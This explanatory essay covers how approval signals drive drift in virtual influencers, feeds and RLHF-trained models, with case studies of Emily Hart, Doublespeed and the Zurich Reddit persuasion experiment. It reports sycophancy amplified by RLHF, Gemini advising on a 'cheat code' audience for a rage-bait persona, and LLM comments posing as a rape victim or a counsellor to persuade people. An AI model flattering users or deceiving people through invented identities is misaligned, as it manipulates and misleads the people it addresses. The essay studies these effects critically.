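# Synthetic personas tuned on engagement data, and what they show about optimizing for human approval

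## How a system comes to be optimized for approval

A synthetic persona is an invented person who exists only in generated images, text or speech, and who may be run by a human or a program. Personas that post on social media, gather followers and earn money from them or from brands are called virtual influencers. A recent example is Emily Hart, a Trump-supporting blonde on Instagram. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that a 22-year-old medical student in India created her. The looks, opinions and posts of such a character are very easy to change, and operators tend to change them towards whatever the audience rewards.

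Companies tune chatbots, advertising copy and news feeds in much the same way, but with more automation. Synthetic personas are the easiest cases to follow because one person can read the engagement data and change the character by hand, and anyone can see the result.

### The loop and its signals

All these systems run the same loop. A person or program produces variants, such as ten captions for a photograph, two answers to a question, or a day's worth of posts. People react to them, and software records an approval signal, which is any human reaction used as a score. The operator or the program then keeps, copies or reinforces the variants that scored well, and the next batch starts from those. A single pass changes little, but the output can change a lot over many passes. Some of that change is drift, which is change that nobody asked for and that comes from optimizing the score.

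Most approval signals on social media are measures of engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent, which platforms can record without asking users anything. Engagement data is plentiful and closely tied to revenue. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Chatbot developers also collect explicit ratings, and each kind of signal misses something different.

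| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Like or thumbs-up | A moment's approval | Whether the content is true, and what the silent majority thought |
| Reply | The urge to respond | Whether the reply came from agreement or anger |
| Share or copied link | Willingness to pass something on | Whether the sharer endorses it or mocks it |
| Watch time, reading time | Attention | Whether the viewer was glad of it afterwards |
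| Return visit, length of a conversation | Habit | The difference between a useful habit and one the user would like to break |
| Payment | Willingness to buy | Whether the buyer understood what was on sale |
| Choice between two answers | Which one a rater preferred | Whether either was any good, and errors the rater could not spot |
| Report, block or mute | Strong objection | Milder dislike |

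Some kinds of engagement reflect users' values much better than others. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked American users of X about their basic values, labelled the values that posts expressed, and compared the two rankings. On their scale, 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Reposts matched users' own values fairly well (0.41 for Democrats, 0.28 for Republicans) and likes somewhat less (0.25 and 0.22). Replies hardly matched (−0.07 and 0.06), and Democrats on average replied to posts that ran slightly against their values. The estimate for replies is shaky, because the labelled engagement came from only 149 people and replies made up 6.8% of engagement events. But it fits the explanation that Michael Bernstein, the senior author, gave to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI,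 that people engage sometimes because they agree and sometimes because they are angry, and platforms treat both as a wish for more.

### What people do and what they say they want

The use of engagement data relies on an assumption from economics that choices show what people want. Revealed preferences are the wants that behaviour suggests, and stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. The two often differ. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the difference with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may want a refill or may hope the host will move it elsewhere, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it.

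Their model splits a user into an impulsive part, which moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, and a reflective part, which weighs the time against other things to do. They count the reflective part's preferences as the user's actual ones. To use invented numbers, suppose the reflective part benefits from an average of 10 items per visit, each worth 1.5, and the time spent on any item is worth 1. The net gain from those 10 items is 5. After that, the user stays only as long as the items appeal to the impulsive part. If half of all items do, the user stays for one extra item on average, and the net gain falls to 4. If 80% do, the user stays for four extra items, so the average visit grows from 11 items to 14 and the net gain falls to 1. If more than five in six do, the average visit leaves the user worse off. The reflective part can foresee this, so the user stops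 visiting. Until then, a manager who tracked only session length would have seen steady improvement.

In the same model, engagement can also be a good guide. If visits grow longer because the reflective part is getting more out of them, longer visits do mean happier users. A platform cannot distinguish the two situations by session length alone, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that this is true even if its only aim is its users' welfare.

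Asking people what they want helps, within limits. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that tend to draw engagement from posts they thought an ideal feed should put first. But they were thinking partly of what other people ought to see, so their answers didn't only reflect what they wanted for themselves. Platforms also get far fewer answers than clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) is based on a one-day workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. It argues that non-engagement signals could improve outcomes for platforms and for society, but lists the quantity and quality of the data among the main obstacles.

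### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A score of this kind is a measurable proxy for what the designer or the audience wants. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

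How much harm optimizing a measure does depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model, in which the measure equals the true goal plus a discrepancy. Picking the items with the highest measure therefore selects partly for the goal and partly for the discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, the damage is slight. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the items with a few enormous discrepancies fill the top of the list. Among the top values, the measure and the goal then correlate negatively, and pushing the measure further does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. The earlier result still held when both had thin tails, but they constructed a case of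 over-optimization with a heavy-tailed discrepancy. Viral posts make heavy tails plausible for social media, though nobody can determine the tail of the discrepancy from like counts.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure that the law covers, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. Regressional failure comes from the ordinary difference between proxy and goal. In extremal failure, the two stop being correlated at extreme values. In adversarial failure, somebody games the proxy, as a seller of fake likes does. Causal failure arises when proxy and goal are correlated but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of this last kind. Informative answers tend to be long, so a system that learns to score answers by length will get longer answers that are no better.

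### Ways of closing the loop

The cases differ mostly in the last step, where the score feeds back into the output. An operator who copies the posts that worked does this step by hand. This is slow, but the operator can decide that some successful posts are not worth repeating.

Best-of-*n* selection automates the choice. A program generates *n* candidates, scores them all and uses only the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model, so its old behaviour returns as soon as the selection stops. A developer can also fine-tune the model on the outputs that scored well. This builds the preference into the model, so it also affects outputs that nobody has scored.

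Human reactions are slow to collect, so many developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people will score an output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits the reward model to their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. This training also optimizes for any mistake the reward model has learned from the raters.

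A ranking algorithm, the program that decides which posts a user sees and in what order, writes nothing. It selects among other people's posts, so its drift appears first in what readers see. The usual design predicts how likely this particular viewer is to take each possible action on a post, and adds the predictions up with weights:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

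X gives this formula in the description of its published code. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predicted actions in a 2026 version of that code. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. The code multiplies each weight by the predicted probability of that action, and reports are very rare, so the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong.

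Two hypothetical posts show how the weights affect ranking. The first has a 10% chance of a like from this viewer, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. The second has a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report, so it scores 0.02 + 0.15 − 0.047, or about 0.123. The second ranks higher because the viewer is more likely to reply to it, even though they are less likely to like it and more likely to report it.

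Someone at the company sets these weights, and they change over time. Epstein and colleagues cite code that Twitter (now X) released in 2023, in which a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. In the later version, the ratio is ten. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* says that platforms change their weights often, and that the 2023 file had already changed once since its release.

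### Drift in one formula

The arithmetic of drift is older than social media. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, published an equation for natural selection that applies to selection of any kind:

change in the average of a trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean of *w*

Here *z* is the trait, and *w* is the selection weight, the number of copies each item leaves in the next round. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is positive when items with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. In Price's classroom example, students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, and the course doesn't change their IQs. The equation then gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who finish.

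Suppose an account has 100 posts, 20 of them divisive. Its operator copies whatever did well, and each divisive post ends up with 1.5 times as many copies as each of the others. Let *z* be 1 for a divisive post and 0 for the rest.

- The mean weight is (20 × 1.5 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.1.
- The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, which is 0.30, minus the product of the two averages, 1.1 × 0.20 = 0.22. That leaves 0.08.
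- The change is 0.08 / 1.1 = 0.073, so the divisive share rises from 20% to 27.3%.

Further rounds at the same rates raise it to 36.0%, 45.8%, 55.9% and, after the fifth round, about 65.5%. Nobody chose divisiveness, and the operator may never have noticed it as a category.

The share of divisive posts can grow even if the audience doesn't like divisiveness, because the formula registers only association. If the divisive posts did well because they were also the shortest, or went out in the evening, their share would climb just as fast. The posts do have to vary, however. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of a line that relates weight to trait, so the covariance is zero if either factor is zero. If an account has no divisive posts, for example, the variance is zero and there are none to copy.

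The same equation describes the machine versions of the loop, but with different weights. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that the change in any behaviour under an idealized form of RLHF equals the behaviour's covariance with a weight that grows exponentially with the reward, divided by the average weight. For best-of-*n* selection, the weight depends on how a candidate ranks among all the outputs the model might produce. With ten candidates, an output with the median score has a weight of about 0.02, and one that scores higher than 95% of possible outputs has a weight of about 6.3.

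They were concerned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. A sycophantic model might agree with a false assertion or confirm a mistaken calculation. If agreeable answers are over-represented among those that score highly, training makes the model more agreeable, for the same reason the imaginary account became more divisive.

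The short formula assumes that copies are exact. The full equation has a second term, which Gardner calls transmission, for systematic differences between an original and its copies. New variants enter through this term. Exact copying cannot produce a post more extreme than the most extreme existing one, but an operator can go well past that limit by making each sequel a little angrier than the original.

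Audiences change too. If followers tire of quarrels after the second round and the advantage disappears, the divisive share stops at 36%, but if the quarrels drive calmer followers away, the advantage grows. Gardner states that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. It is a way to calculate the change from the weights, and somebody still has to find out what the weights are and whether they last.

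An operator can also refuse to copy certain posts, and a platform can delete them or show them to fewer people. In the example, copying divisive posts a third less often would lower their weight from 1.5 to 1 and end the drift. X already makes similar cuts for other purposes. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75 and lowers the score of each further post by the same author, to a floor of 25%.

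## Virtual influencers adjusted to their audiences: Lil Miquela, Emily Hart and Doublespeed

Operators of virtual influencers differ in how much they rely on software to adjust their characters to audiences. A team wrote the character Lil Miquela by hand. The student behind Emily Hart watched his view counts and took advice from a chatbot. The start-up Doublespeed tells customers that its characters learn by themselves, but outsiders know less about how this works than about the other two cases.

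### Lil Miquela

Lil Miquela's first Instagram post dates from 23 April 2016. According to *Explaining AI influencer* (Rijo, 2026), Trevor McFedries and Sara DeCou created her with computer-generated imagery (CGI) and did not tell viewers what she was. In April 2018, her followers learned through a staged "hack" of the account that the Los Angeles start-up Brud had made both her and a rival character. That June, *Time* named her one of the 25 most influential people on the internet. Dapper Labs bought Brud in 2021.

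Little is on record about how her audience shaped this story. Complaints about a May 2019 Calvin Klein advertisement that paired her with the model Bella Hadid led to an apology, but they concerned only that advertisement. Rijo describes no case of Brud changing her looks, opinions or plot because a post had done well. We can't tell from the posts whether the writers revealed her origins because followers kept asking about them or planned the scene from the start.

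Lil Miquela's production method limited how closely anyone could fit her to an audience. Artists built the early personas in 3D software and rendered them frame by frame, so every new version took work. From 2023, image generators could keep a face consistent across hundreds of posts, and one person could try a new version of a character every day with an hour's work.

### Emily Hart

The student who created Emily Hart uses the pseudonym Sam. He told KQED that he wanted money for travel and a possible move to the United States, and that a part-time job would have paid about $100 a month. On Instagram he came across an AI-generated blonde soldier who posed with Donald Trump and had an enormous following. He decided to make something similar.

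He first tried to create an Indian woman, but the image generator made her look fake, and he concluded that Indian men would not pay as American men do. He made the next character American. Google's chatbot Gemini advised him to give her a personality and supplied her name. She became a nurse from Buffalo who lived in New York City.

Sam began posting as Emily in January 2026, at first without much politics. He recalled that the first four or five private messages all came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies. He also asked Gemini how to make her more appealing. The Independent's *Medical student from India who created AI conservative influencer* (2026) cites a transcript that the magazine WIRED reviewed, in which Gemini warned that a generic "hot girl" would compete with "a million other models". Sam then listed some options, and Gemini picked the conservative one. Its reasons,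 as quoted in ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026), were that older conservative men in the US often have more disposable income and are more loyal. It called the niche a "cheat code". (MAGA stands for Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again".)

Google disputes that its chatbot took a political side. In a statement printed in The Daily Beast's *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model*, a spokesperson said that Gemini is designed to answer requests without conveying particular beliefs, and that the user had asked how to reach an audience with specific political views. If The Independent has the sequence right, that description is incomplete, because Gemini also helped choose the audience, though for commercial reasons and from a list Sam had written.

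The accounts also differ on the order of events. KQED reports that older conservatives wrote to the generic nurse, and Sam then gave her a political makeover. The Daily Beast reports that he turned to Gemini because generic pictures had failed. So either the audience or the chatbot may have pointed him to the niche. But he had the soldier with the Trump pictures in mind all along, and her success was a kind of engagement data.

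From then on he spent between half an hour and an hour a day on posts supporting gun rights and opposing abortion and immigration, though he held none of these views. KQED reports that more divisive captions got more engagement. One typical caption offered Emily's views on Christianity, abortion and deportation as reasons to unfollow her, which invited opponents to respond as well. Sam called this "rage bait" and told WIRED that angry comments from liberals also helped spread the posts. X's ranking formula similarly gives replies a large weight, whatever their tone.

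Sam's most effective trick, which was not political, was to make clips of four to six seconds that showed Emily in ordinary clothes and insert a picture of her in a swimsuit for a split second. Viewers tried to pause at the right moment, missed, and played the clip again, up to six times by his estimate. Playing a five-second clip five times adds 25 seconds of watch time, as much as a 25-second clip that someone enjoyed to the end. Sam said that his normal clips got 200 or 300 views and these got 10,000 to 50,000. He believed that Instagram treated the replays as a sign of quality and promoted the clips. That is plausible, but he could not see how Instagram ranked the clips, and the swimsuit picture may also have attracted likes and shares.

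Some of Emily's features came from the limits of the image generator. It often got her hair and eyes wrong, so Sam covered them with a red MAGA cap and sunglasses, which she wore indoors and at night. The cap also pleased the audience, so anyone who studied only the finished posts would attribute it entirely to politics.

Sam then tried a liberal counterpart with dyed red hair and a nose ring, who posed with coffee in a fashionable part of Brooklyn. She flopped, with commenters calling her AI slop, and Sam concluded that liberals are better at spotting generated images. EJ Dickson, who reported the story for WIRED, told KQED that the second character was also generic and less developed. Sam was busy with Emily at the time, and he seems to have tried a liberal version only once. To test whether politics made the difference, he would have needed two new accounts with the same face, poses and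 posting times but different captions.

Sam earned the money through Fanvue, a subscription site that allows AI-generated models, and by selling T-shirts. Fanvue offers a tool that writes replies based on earlier chats, so he could automate much of the correspondence. He says he told paying subscribers that Emily was artificial. Two or three wrote that they had already guessed and would support her anyway, because she supported Trump and the Republicans. One message ended with "We don't care," and Sam said many subscribers felt the same way.

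This is weak evidence about the audience as a whole, because people who minded could cancel and those who would have minded most may never have paid. Dickson also described buyers who asked whether Emily was real and then talked about their loneliness and their marriages. In her view, they were willing to suspend disbelief for a feeling of intimacy. That is different from not caring about the truth, though the subscription fee is the same in both cases.

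### Reconciling the numbers

Published figures for Emily's following differ by a factor of several hundred. BroBible's *Female MAGA Influencer Revealed To Be Male Med Student Using AI* reported that Sam had millions of followers, while an X user quoted by ThePrint found only 3,800. View counts vary as widely. The Daily Dot gave the highest, 3 to 10 million for many of her Reels (Instagram's short videos).

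| Figure | Where it comes from | How it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 followers after three weeks, 14,000 to 15,000 a week later | Sam, to KQED | The most detailed account |
| More than 10,000 followers within a month | WIRED, summarized by ThePrint | Agrees with the first |
| 3,800 followers | An X user, quoted by ThePrint | Written after Instagram removed the account, so probably about another page |
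| Millions of followers | BroBible | Probably confuses views with followers |
| 200 to 300 views per clip, or 10,000 to 50,000 with the hidden picture | Sam, to KQED | Plausible for the early weeks |
| 20 million views in all | Sam, to KQED | Needs only a few very successful Reels |
| 3 to 5 million views for every Reel | Sam, to WIRED, quoted by The Daily Beast | Can be true of only a few Reels |

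Emily most likely had three slow weeks and then a few hits. Reaching 20 million views would take 400 clips at 50,000 views each, but only four to seven at 3 to 5 million each. The claim about "every Reel" therefore cannot apply to the whole run. If the totals are right, Emily gained about one follower for every 1,300 views, so most views did not lead even to a follow.

Instagram removed the account in February for "fraudulent" activity, so it had posted for at most two months, with perhaps a few dozen rounds of trial and error.

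### What one success can show

Nearly all of this comes from Sam's own account. WIRED saw the Gemini transcript, but most other outlets retold WIRED's interview, so their coverage adds no independent evidence. OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and its summary is labeled as AI-generated, so it isn't official confirmation either.

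Claims about earnings deserve particular caution, partly because stories about successful personas are themselves engagement bait. Sam reported making a few thousand dollars a month, which is modest for the trade. The Barcelona agency behind the virtual model Aitana López has given figures from €4,000 to about $17,000 a month, but Rijo points out that none were audited. In *No one actually likes AI influencers*, Broderick (2026) traced a more extreme claim from October 2026, when accounts on X announced that a days-old TikTok character called Juanito Bravo had made $13,700 from one clip. Broderick could find no basis for the number. One of the people who promoted it posted, then deleted, an admission that he was only after payments from X's rewards programme.

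Survivorship bias is harder to correct for. Dickson found a genre of similar accounts, and another, Jessica Foster, reached a million followers. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that such accounts multiply because they are easy to make and customize and offer a clear way to earn money. Most of the failures go unreported. If 2,000 people each launched a persona with a 1 in 400 chance of a hit, whatever the character's politics, about five would succeed. Each of the five could then describe a winning recipe in good faith, because the posts they copied did do better than the ones before.

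The evidence that politics had a real effect comes from three comparisons within Sam's own work: generic Emily with political Emily, mild captions with divisive ones, and conservative content with liberal content. All three point the same way, but none separates the effect of politics from other factors. View counts have been published only for the hidden-picture clips, which tested something else.

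Emily's politics also weren't strictly drift, since Sam wanted them. He was after money and attention, so he studied what Trump supporters shared online and gave it to them. But the case does show how little the operator's own opinions mattered. Sam used to joke with his friends about how foolish Trump's supporters were, yet he produced pro-Trump material every day because people rewarded it. A sincere believer who saw the same view counts might have posted much the same captions.

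### Doublespeed

Sam ran one main account and read the results himself. Doublespeed, a San Francisco company founded in 2025, sells the same activity in bulk. In *Doublespeed*, a profile on the website of its investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the company promises "autonomous creators" that "learn from every interaction" and become more valuable over time. It also says one person can now do the work of a 30-person team at a tenth of the cost. The company had four employees at the time.

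"Learn" here could mean that an employee pastes last week's best captions into a prompt, that software generates many posts and keeps the ones with the highest predicted scores, or that the company fine-tunes a model on its best-performing content. Only the last of these would change the model itself. The profile, a sales pitch on an investor's website, does not specify a method, and no outsider has checked whether the accounts improve at all.

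The metric a system is tuned on matters as much as the tuning method. Doublespeed advertises "driving conversions", which usually means purchases or sign-ups. A system that learned from sales would drift towards whatever sells, which may not be what gets the most likes. For example, an angry caption may get many replies without bringing in any customers.

Journalists have established more about what Doublespeed produces than about how it learns. 404 Media reported in *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* that the company generates both accounts and posts with AI, and that a human does about 5% of the work as a final touch-up. It also said that this clearly breaks the major platforms' rules on inauthentic behaviour. Doublespeed did not answer the reporters' questions.

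In late 2025 a hacker broke into Doublespeed's systems. According to a 404 Media article quoted in Schneier's *AI Advertising Company Hacked* (2025), the company was running at least hundreds of AI-generated accounts from more than 1,000 smartphones, and the hacker could take control of the phones. The hack also revealed which products the accounts were promoting, often without the required notice that the posts were advertisements. The hacker said he had reported the vulnerability on 31 October and still had access when the article appeared. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports that someone later broke in again and tried to make the accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist".

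The hack confirms the scale and the hidden advertising, but it neither supports nor undermines the claim about learning. Testing that claim would require the company's records of which posts it kept, what it changed afterwards, and whether the new posts did better than ones made without the feedback.

If the claim is true, Doublespeed is a better candidate for real drift than Emily Hart. Hundreds of accounts vary far more than one, which gives selection more to act on. Sam also knowingly wrote or approved each divisive caption, whereas a Doublespeed employee who touches up the last 5% of a post may never notice that the rest has been getting more aggressive for months.

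### Which traits go with reach

*Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement* (Merlo, 2026) examined 157 human-like female profiles on Instagram, each with more than 100,000 followers. The study left out male profiles because only five met the criteria, too few to compare.

The study measured reach as the number of impressions a video received, with 20 million as the threshold for an extreme success. It measured engagement as the like rate, which is likes divided by followers. It also coded profiles as "CGI-like" if the character was visibly artificial and "photorealistic" if a viewer could mistake it for a real person. A second coder checked a fifth of the sample and largely agreed (Cohen's κ = 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement).

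| Trait | Group of top posts | Share of that group | Share of all 157 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGI-like | Videos with over 20 million impressions | 7 of 12 (58%) | 9% |
| CGI-like | Videos with a like rate above 1 | 2 of 11 (18%) | 9% |
| Photorealistic | Videos with a like rate above 1 | 9 of 11 (82%) | 91% |
| Dark hair and dark eyes | Images with a like rate above 1 | 6 of 8 (75%) | 62% |

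The last column supports only the first half of Merlo's conclusion that a CGI look goes with reach and photorealism with likes. Photorealistic profiles dominate the videos with the highest like rates because they dominate the sample, and their share of those videos is slightly smaller than their share of the sample. CGI-like profiles are over-represented by a factor of more than six among the videos with the highest reach and about two among those with the highest like rates, although the second figure is based on only two profiles.

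Even the result for reach may have little to do with looks. Impressions are an absolute count, so big accounts have an advantage, and some of the CGI-like profiles have very large followings. Accounts from Lil Miquela's generation had years to build an audience before generated faces became common. To isolate the effect of looks, the study would have had to compare CGI-like and photorealistic accounts of similar age and size.

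The finding about hair and eyes is even weaker. If 62% of all profiles have dark hair and dark eyes, a random group of eight would include at least six of them more than a third of the time. Consistency of character is central to the study, but it has no comparison group. About 78% of the profiles kept a stable look and story, but all the profiles studied were already successful, and failed personas might have been just as consistent.

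Likes were also hard to interpret. Three of the eleven videos with the highest like rates showed extremely obese characters. The study suggests that viewers may have found them refreshingly authentic or may have been laughing at them, but the data don't show which. An operator who copied these videos to get more likes would not know why viewers had liked them.

Merlo acknowledges most of these limits. The study includes no statistical tests, and the researchers found profiles through their own Instagram account, whose history may have influenced what they saw. Instagram was also promoting short videos at the time. The survey is useful as a description of large accounts, but a new operator can't learn from it what would make an account grow.

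### Disclosure rules

Advertising law and AI law set separate requirements for these accounts. The US Federal Trade Commission revised its endorsement guides in 2023 to include as endorsers anything that "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". Rijo reads this to mean that a synthetic persona promoting another company's product requires the same disclosure as a human endorser. On that reading, the advertisements that the Doublespeed hack exposed needed a disclosure, whether or not a real person appeared in them.

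New York has gone further with New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), which requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously any "synthetic performer" they know is in an advertisement. A synthetic performer is a digital creation intended to look like a human performer but not recognizable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, AI translation of a human performer, and promotion for films, games and similar works that use the performer in the same way. Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, reported that the law took effect on 9 June 2026, strongly supported by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and opposed by advertising associations, which said it would create legal uncertainty. Because the law covers only advertisements for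 goods and services, it would probably apply to Emily's T-shirt promotions but not to her captions about immigration.

Other jurisdictions have rules that apply to AI-generated content or to interactions with AI. India's advertising standards body has required virtual influencers since 2021 to tell consumers that they are not dealing with a real person. China has required visible labels and metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video since September 2025. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system and that anyone who publishes a deep fake label it. Rijo takes the first requirement to cover personas that chat with followers. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the European Commission's guidelines count AI-generated material as a deep fake if it "resembles an existing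 person", thing, place or event and gives a false impression of being genuine. That wording covers an invented face less clearly than a copied one. Another firm, Reed Smith, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Platforms also have their own rules. Meta, which owns Instagram, says that it requires AI labels on photorealistic video and realistic audio but not on images, which made up most of Emily's output, although The Daily Beast wrote that Instagram should have labelled her posts. Instagram has since closed much of this gap with an "AI-generated profile" label for accounts built around a synthetic person. According to Outlook Business' *Instagram’s New AI Rule*, the company notifies accounts it believes lack the label and can make them ineligible for recommendations until the owner adds it or wins an appeal. Labelled profiles keep their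 reach, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. For an account like Emily's, which grew by reaching strangers, losing recommendations would probably hurt far more than a $1,000 fine.

Whether disclosure changes what audiences reward is a separate question. Instagram told Net Influencer that users dislike discovering later that a seemingly human profile is generated, while Emily's remaining subscribers said they didn't care. These reports are compatible because the people who complain to a platform and the people who pay for a persona are different groups. Merlo's CGI-like profiles show that a visibly artificial character can reach an enormous audience, but a cartoonish face is different from a label on a realistic one, and the study did not measure what viewers believed.

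A label could also make a persona less popular without making it less divisive. In the earlier example of the account with 100 posts, divisive posts had a weight of 1.5 and the others 1, which raised the divisive share from 20% to 27.3% in one round. If a label halved the response to every post, the weights would fall to 0.75 and 0.5. The covariance would fall from 0.08 to 0.04 and the mean weight from 1.1 to 0.55, so their ratio would still be 0.073 and the divisive share would still rise to 27.3%.

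The label would slow that drift only if it reduced engagement with divisive posts more than with other posts. That might happen if people lose interest in arguing with a nurse they know isn't real. But the subscribers who wrote to Sam had already guessed that Emily was generated and stayed for her politics, which suggests that at least part of the audience wouldn't lose interest.

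## Accounts built to change minds: the University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran synthetic personas on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and every direct reply must challenge some part of the post. If a comment makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta" (∆). Approval is much harder to earn there than it was for Emily Hart, whose audience could reward her with a replay or an angry comment. During the experiment, the researchers did not tell anyone on the forum that language models were writing the personas' comments.

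### The delta as an approval signal

A delta is more deliberate than a like, which takes one tap and can mean almost anything. The user has to type the delta into a public reply, and usually gives a reason. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' short draft, reproduces a discussion about paying teachers more if their subjects are in high demand. One commenter suggested raising every teacher's pay instead. The poster awarded a delta and explained that raising everyone's pay would both prevent a shortage and make the jobs competitive.

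Deltas are also rare. *I understand your perspective* (2026) reports 7,254 comments with deltas among 864,890 comments on social and political posts, or about one in 120.

All this makes the delta a better proxy for persuasion than a like is, but people can be persuaded by things that aren't true. A poster who changes their mind because of a trauma counselor's experience gives a sincere delta even if the counselor doesn't exist. A delta can also mark a small change of view, and nobody checks later whether it lasted.

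### Three ways to write a comment

The researchers' program randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, the researchers first used another model to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from up to 100 of that person's recent posts and comments. The third condition, called "community aligned", was the only one that involved training on approval data. It used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier comments awarded deltas.

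All three conditions also used best-of-*n* selection, in which the program generated 16 candidate replies and a language model judged them in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments, and the winning reply was posted after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The draft describes no step that fitted the judge to real deltas, so the tournament optimized for a model's judgments.

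| Condition | What the comment was based on | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Personalized | The post and guesses about the poster | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Community aligned | The post, with a model fine-tuned on delta-winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Direct replies by other users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The model tuned on deltas earned them about half as often as the generic models did. If each condition had about 160 posts, the gap is roughly two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Personalization made no detectable difference.

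Part of the gap may come from the choice of models, because the other two conditions also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The training data are another likely cause. Humans wrote the delta-winning comments, and a model that imitates them may lose whatever made its usual writing more persuasive. The researchers also used only successful comments, so nothing in the training data separated the features that won deltas from those that most comments on the forum share, such as tone or length.

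### How large the advantage was

The draft reports that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human baseline rate. The baseline favours humans in one respect, because it credits a direct reply with any delta awarded in the thread below it. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. This may favour the AI, because the remaining posters would be easier to persuade if stubborn posters are more likely to delete their posts or have them removed. The researchers do not explain whether they also excluded deleted posts from the baseline.

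The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. This rougher figure probably includes comments on deleted posts, but it is still almost three times the baseline.

Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* also objected that the study did not control for bots and trolls, or for how the forum's reward system works. Ordinary commenters are a weak comparison too, because many of them may not be trying very hard. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans.

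### The invented identities

The researchers launched 34 accounts. According to the moderators, the personas included a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

These were extreme cases of a common habit. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission, and checked samples by hand. The account claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a nationality, in 42.9% of the comments, and cited personal experience as authority in 64.7%. One account, arguing against rule by intellectuals, claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts.

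Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier studies in which human commenters on the forum made such appeals to authority much less often, though those studies looked at different threads. Nobody has shown that the invented identities won more deltas, and outsiders can't compare the conditions because the released archive doesn't record which one each comment came from.

### The complaint and the responses

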